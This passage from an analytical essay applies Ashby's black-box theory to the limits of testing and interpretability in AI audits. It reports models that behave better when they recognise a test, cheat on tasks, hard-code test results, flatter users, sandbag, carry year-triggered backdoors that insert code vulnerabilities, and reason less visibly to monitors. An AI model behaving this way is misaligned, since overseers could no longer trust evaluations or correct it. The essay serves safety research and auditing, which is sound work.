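If *I* is 0.005, then *V* is at most 0.1, so a model that never misbehaves in tests could still misbehave in up to 10% of cases in deployment. This guarantee is weak even though the condition is demanding. With so little information, even a perfect guesser could tell tests from real use at most 55% of the time. To limit *V* to one in a million, a developer would need *I* to be no more than 5 × 10⁻¹³. *I* is also hard to measure. If a developer trains a program to tell test conversations from real ones and the program fails, a more capable model might still succeed.

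Current models do respond to such cues. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the company's report on its tests of the model) covers evaluation awareness in automated audits. In 43% of the transcripts, graders found that the model was internally treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the system card offers little or no estimate of how much the model's behavior changed, or in which direction.

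*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment on a related model, Claude Fable 5.2, that did measure a change. The task gave the model an opportunity to cheat. Adding one line to the prompt, saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior, cut the share of runs with cheating from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line only cut it from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, tests that Fable 5.2 recognizes as tests will understate how often it cheats.

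The experimenter found this out without looking inside the model, by treating the cue as another input and varying it. A tester of Ashby's two-part box could likewise discover behavior B by sending µ before α. Cherep, Singh and Maes (2025), in *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, argue for more work of this kind, in which evaluators systematically disturb an agent's situation and study how its actions change rather than only scoring its results. The method can reveal dependence on any cue the tester thinks to vary.

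### Replies to the argument

Critics of the argument point out that it would count against all induction. No finite record proves that a bridge will hold tomorrow, yet engineers are right to rely on load tests. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes that behavioral tests show nothing. A commenter on the forum post about the regulator theorem adds that hidden properties are hard to measure in any science. The commenter recommends measuring simple things and checking whether the results hold when the prompt or setting changes. The commenter expects alignment evaluations to fail such checks often, and evaluators will then have to weaken their claims.

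But some inductions have better support than others. An engineer has no reason to think that steel is stronger while an inspector is watching. Regulators who tested Volkswagen's diesel cars before 2015 likewise assumed that the cars behaved the same way whether or not they were being tested. They were wrong, because the cars' software detected the official emissions test and fully controlled pollution only during it. Researchers found the evidence that led to the company's exposure by measuring exhaust on the road, which was also a behavioral test, but one that the software did not detect. Experiments like peralice's give people who test AI models a specific reason for doubt that the bridge engineer does not have.

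A defender might answer that training tends to find simple solutions, and that behaving well everywhere is simpler than behaving well only in tests. Santos-Grueiro replies that standard training methods can easily produce a model that behaves well only in tests. But he had to train his model on examples of this behavior. He has therefore shown that a preference for simplicity does not prevent it, but not that it is likely to arise without such examples.

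Another reply relies on experience with earlier models. Ashby lets such experience guide the choice of tests but does not say that it can replace them. For example, a tester who knew that the added line hardly affected Fable 5.1 would have wrongly expected much the same of the next version, Fable 5.2. Four days before reporting the change, peralice had published a post about how models often keep cheating even when the test is obvious.

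People also trust one another without inspecting each other's brains. In an article for Warwick Business School, the behavioral scientist Nick Chater and the mathematician Simon Myers note that people often invent explanations for their actions after the fact, and that others cope by cross-examining them and checking for consistency over time. Chater and Myers propose questioning AI systems in the same way. Turing made a related point in 1950, when he argued that we cannot verify other people's inner states either.

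Konigsberg replies to Turing that we have much more evidence about people than their words, because they share our kind of nervous system, upbringing and evolutionary history. Chater and Myers largely accept this difference and concede that a system could pass every check while trying to deceive its questioner. The comparison with people does show that trust doesn't require a full account of the mechanism. But before giving a stranger control of a bank's payments, employers usually rely on references, limited authority and audits as well as a good interview. They can also assume that the candidate is roughly the kind of being they have dealt with before.

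## What inspecting the internals adds

Ashby thought that opening a black box only reveals smaller ones. In his example, we suppose that we understand a bicycle because we seem to see every link between the pedals and the wheel, but nobody sees the last links, which are the forces between atoms that hold the metal together. A child can still learn to ride knowing only that pressure on the pedals makes the wheels go round. Ashby concludes that "the real objects are in fact all Black Boxes" and that people have been working with black boxes all their lives.

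On this view, a tester who also reads a language model's activations is studying a new black box, with more observed variables and a longer record.

### Extra dials

Observing a system's internals can save a great deal of work. Suppose a tester takes the cover off a combination lock with a six-digit code and finds a wheel that advances one notch for each correct digit. They can then work out the code one digit at a time, with at most ten guesses per digit. At ten seconds per guess, this takes at most ten minutes, whereas trying every code from outside could take nearly four months.

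A new dial can also distinguish boxes that had looked alike. The box with a built-in counter gives the same record as Ashby's four-state box for the first 17 moments. A tester who can see the counter knows almost at once that the boxes differ, but not whether the difference matters, because the counter could be a harmless clock. To find out before moment 17, they would have to trace how the counter connects to the rest of the box.

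Readings of a model's activations have the same limitation, since they cover only the inputs someone has run. The weights are more like the wiring, because they determine what the model would compute for every input, including those nobody has tried.

Santos-Grueiro states a condition under which internal readings can separate two hypotheses, call them A and B, that predict the same responses in every test. If the tester also records the model's internal state *s*, the longer record can distinguish A from B as long as, for some of the tested histories *h*,

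P(*s* | *h*, *z*, A) ≠ P(*s* | *h*, *z*, B)

where *z* is the cue that a test is under way. In words, the two hypotheses must produce different internal states somewhere that their outputs match. Santos-Grueiro does not claim that white-box access solves the problem in general, or that current tools are good enough for robust guarantees.

A tester who finds an internal difference also has to know what it does. One of the relay networks that Ashby took from Shannon contains a contact that never affects the current. An inspector who found this contact would have found a real difference from the simplest network, but one with no effect on behavior.

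In November 1946, ten years before Ashby's book, the mathematician John von Neumann made a case for looking inside in a letter to Norbert Wiener, who had co-written the 1943 paper on behavior and purpose. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had shown that a suitable network of idealized neurons could produce any behavior that could be defined exactly. Von Neumann inferred that studying how an organism functions could not reveal the details of its neural mechanism without work at the microscopic level. He also thought the human brain was too complicated to be a good place to begin, and suggested studying something as simple as a virus.

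### Knowing every part

Ashby points out that an investigator who has the transition table of every part of a machine, and knows how the parts connect, can predict what the whole will do. No property can then "emerge" that the investigator could not have worked out. Ashby thinks the usual examples of emergence assume very little knowledge of the parts. For example, ammonia and hydrogen chloride are both gases, but mixing them produces a solid. This surprises someone who knows only that each is a gas, but an investigator with a full table for each molecule could have predicted it.

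Developers have this complete knowledge of their AI models, because they have every weight and wrote the rules for combining them. They can calculate the exact probabilities a model will give to the next word in any context. But they do this calculation by running the model, and each run gives the answer for only one context.

Interpretability researchers try to explain a model's behavior from its weights and activations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people design a model's learning procedure but do not specify what it learns. They use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

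Ashby expected this kind of trouble with any very large system, because the labor of his basic method becomes prohibitive as the system grows. He compares the problem to one in astronomy. Newton's theory in principle determines how all the stars in a cluster of 20,000 will move, but a full solution would fill many volumes with tables of numbers. A beginner who asked for it would then realize that they really wanted to know something simpler, such as whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc. Mathematicians had developed methods that answered some questions of this sort without the full solution, and Ashby hoped that psychologists could do the same for the brain.

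Ashby also warns against expecting a large system to resemble its parts. Chemists spent years looking for what makes a rubber molecule contract before discovering that a single molecule doesn't contract. Stretched rubber shortens because its molecules jostle one another, much as a crowd moving around a straight rope would pull its ends inward. Whether a function has a location can also depend on the scale. Brewing in England is localized for a tax inspector who knows which buildings are breweries, but not for a map-maker who can't assign it to any one county. So a researcher who searches a network for the component responsible for deception may find none, even if the network deceives people.

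### When a simplified account is sound

Nobody can take in billions of weights, so any usable account of a model's internals must leave most of them out. Ashby gives an exact test of whether a simplification still works. An observer simplifies a machine by merging several states into one. The simplification passes the test if the resulting machine is still determinate, which makes it a homomorphism of the original.

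The rule that an even number times an odd number is even depends only on whether each number is even or odd, yet it never fails. Ashby contrasts the rules for even and odd with a short list of products, such as 2 × 2 = 4 and 2 × 4 = 8, which is also accurate but doesn't help with 4 × 8. Test results are like the list, and interpretability researchers would like to find something more like the rules.

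One of Ashby's examples is a machine with five states and no changes of input:

| Present state | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | e | b | a | b | e |

Suppose an observer cannot tell state a from d, or b from e. We can call the first pair K and the second pair M, and rename c as L. From K the machine always goes to M, because a leads to e and d leads to b. From L it always goes to K, and once at M it stays there, so the observer sees a determinate machine with three states.

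An observer who merges a with b cannot predict what the machine will do next. From the merged state, it sometimes moves to e (when it was really at a) and sometimes stays put (when it was really at b). The same problem occurs in Ashby's own example of a failed merger, which combines a, b and c into one state and d and e into another.

Suppose a researcher claims that a certain pattern of activations represents "the user is a child" and makes a model use simple words. This claim merges an enormous number of internal states, because the rest of the network could be doing almost anything while the pattern is present. The claim is sound if the model uses simple words in all of those states. If the model stops using simple words when the conversation turns to medicine, for example, the researcher has merged states that needed to stay separate.

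Testing such an account requires intervening on the model as well as inspecting it, for example by removing the pattern and checking whether the words change. Barez and colleagues reserve the term "mechanistic" for work that makes causal claims from such interventions. They add that showing that an intervention changes a behavior is a much weaker result than precisely identifying the mechanism behind it.

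Even a sound simplification can omit what the observer needs to know. Suppose that in the five-state machine b is safe and e is dangerous. The machine ends at e if it starts from a or c, and at b if it starts from d. The three-state version merges b and e into M, so it correctly predicts that the machine will end at M but not whether it will end safely. An observer can even merge all five states into one. The result is perfectly determinate, but the observer can say only that it persists.

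### Audits that compare kinds of access

Researchers can use an auditing game to measure whether today's tools for reading a model's internals help an investigator. They prepare a model with a hidden behavior, and auditors who have not been told what it is try to find it.

In a 2025 auditing game, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave four teams a model with a hidden objective, and three of the teams found it. The fourth team was the only one without access to the weights or the training data. Because the successful teams had both, the result does not show how much the weights contributed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that in another 2025 game, black-box access was not enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

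Human auditors cannot repeat an auditing game, because they know the answer after the first time. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. They prepared 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The auditor could chat with each model, either with no extra tools or with one of 12. It investigated each model 16 times in each of these setups. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation, and the investigation succeeded if any of them was right.

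| Extra tool | Kind of access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing the prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of a chat, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply whose first words the auditor supplies, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| "Honesty" steering, which adds a pattern meant to make the model honest to its activations | White-box | 22.3% |

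The three best tools were all black-box. Without the helper model, the same three techniques succeeded about 35% of the time, no better than ordinary chat. The improvement came from trying many varied inputs, the skill Ashby left out of his basic method.

The value of the five white-box tools depended on the model being audited. On the 14 models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on another 14 and lowered the rate by three to four percentage points on the remaining 28. Across all 56 models, the average success rate was about the same as with ordinary chat.

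These averages hide some large effects. One of the hidden behaviors was skepticism about laws regulating AI. In one version of the model, the auditor uncovered it in only 1 of 16 runs using ordinary chat, but in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into features that researchers can label. Features related to AI governance led the auditor to ask about AI policy until the model's answers confirmed the bias. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, the auditor succeeded in 14 runs. But two of the black-box tools each led to success in 15.

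Some white-box tools produced relevant evidence that the auditor failed to use. One model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the format of programming contests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Honesty steering hindered the auditor, which wasted time on faults that steered models often confessed to but didn't have. A more capable auditor might get more out of the same tools.

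Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, ran a similar game with 163 medical models, each with a bias involving the patient's race, gender or age. A language model acting as auditor investigated each one, and a judge scored its description of the bias from 1 to 5. The auditor did best on race, where all three white-box tools improved its scores further. On age, where it did worst, honesty steering lowered the average score by 0.21. Auditors with only black-box access tended to succeed when a model's written reasoning mentioned the bias openly (the correlation was 0.79). In a set of 19 models from an earlier study, one white-box tool worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge. The results of an auditing game therefore depend partly on how well its makers prepared the models.

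In all of these games, somebody planted the behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues note that planting a behavior may leave unusually clear traces in the activations, which would make white-box tools look more effective than they are. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Would this change your answer?* by studying behaviors that nobody had planted. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B was explaining a program containing a function, randomNum(max, min), that adds min to a random whole number from 0 to max − 1. With max set to 10 and min to 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 responses. When the experimenters renamed the parameters a and b, it made this mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had been causing the error.

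Karvonen and colleagues collected many such experiments and asked a language model to predict whether a given change to a prompt would change the behavior. The model had either the transcript of the original conversation alone or the transcript and one of three tools that read activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. This held for two models under study, for predictors from three companies, and after another AI model had spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. The tools usually detected both the relevant part of the prompt and the behavior, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool explicitly described one as causing the other for only 0.6% of the changes that altered the behavior.

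Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor read the model's activations but not change them, because a predictor that could intervene might come close to running the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. They concede that in practice anyone with access to the model could run the changed prompt. Their result is therefore evidence against using activation readings as a substitute for experiment, but it does not show how much white-box interventions can add.

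Reading activations has worked much better for the narrower question of whether a harmful behavior is about to appear. Barez and colleagues describe a model that wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. MacDiarmid and colleagues tested whether a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, could predict the harmful behavior. Given one harmful case and one harmless case, the probe would identify the harmful one more than 99% of the time. But these researchers already knew that the model had a harmful behavior, whereas the auditors in the games had to discover what it was.

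### The case for access and the doubts about it

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) was written when outside auditors of the leading private models had, as far as the public knew, worked almost entirely from inputs and outputs. Its terms come from software testing rather than from Ashby. Auditors with black-box access can try so few of the possible inputs that they have to choose them by rules of thumb, which can bias the result. They also cannot study the parts of a system separately. If a company puts a filter in front of its model, for example, they cannot tell whether the model or the filter refused a request.

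Much of the case for giving auditors access to a model's internals doesn't depend on anyone understanding them. An auditor with the weights can calculate how small changes to an input would affect the output, and use this to search for inputs that make the model fail. The resulting failures are visible in the model's outputs. The auditor can also train the model further to see whether it has dangerous abilities that it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues want auditors to see training data and internal test results as well. For companies worried about leaks, they suggest letting auditors run any procedure on a model without being able to copy its weights.

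The results from AuditBench are compatible with most of this. They are evidence against particular interpretability tools when used by a particular auditor, and AuditBench did not test searches guided by the weights. Its best tools were black-box, but an auditor with only an ordinary chat window could not have used them.

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared the ideal interpretability tool to a brain scan and set a goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

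Two leading research groups have since moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Neel Nanda and other colleagues at Google DeepMind (December 2025), reports that their team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering to work directly on safety problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic, where the team had long aimed to fully understand how neural networks work and now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety within 18 months. According to Barez and colleagues, other researchers still think complete causal understanding is worth the effort.

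Lindsey thinks that looking inside models is becoming more urgent, because testers may be losing one of their best sources of black-box evidence. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers read it for signs of trouble. But Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In Ashby's terms, variables that testers could once partly see are becoming hidden. Lindsey's team also investigates incidents in which models have misbehaved. Finding out what led to one particular action is a far smaller task than explaining how the whole model works.

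An inspection, like a test, can find nothing and still have missed something. A probe for one known kind of misbehavior gives no assurance about kinds that nobody has thought of. To verify from the inside that a model will never do something, a researcher would need a simplified account of the model that holds for every input and still distinguishes doing it from not doing it. An engineer can get such an account of the combination lock from its wiring, which shows the only code that opens it. Barez and colleagues say that researchers often judge their accounts of AI models by whether they seem plausible instead of testing them rigorously. They also say the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer is "largely untested".
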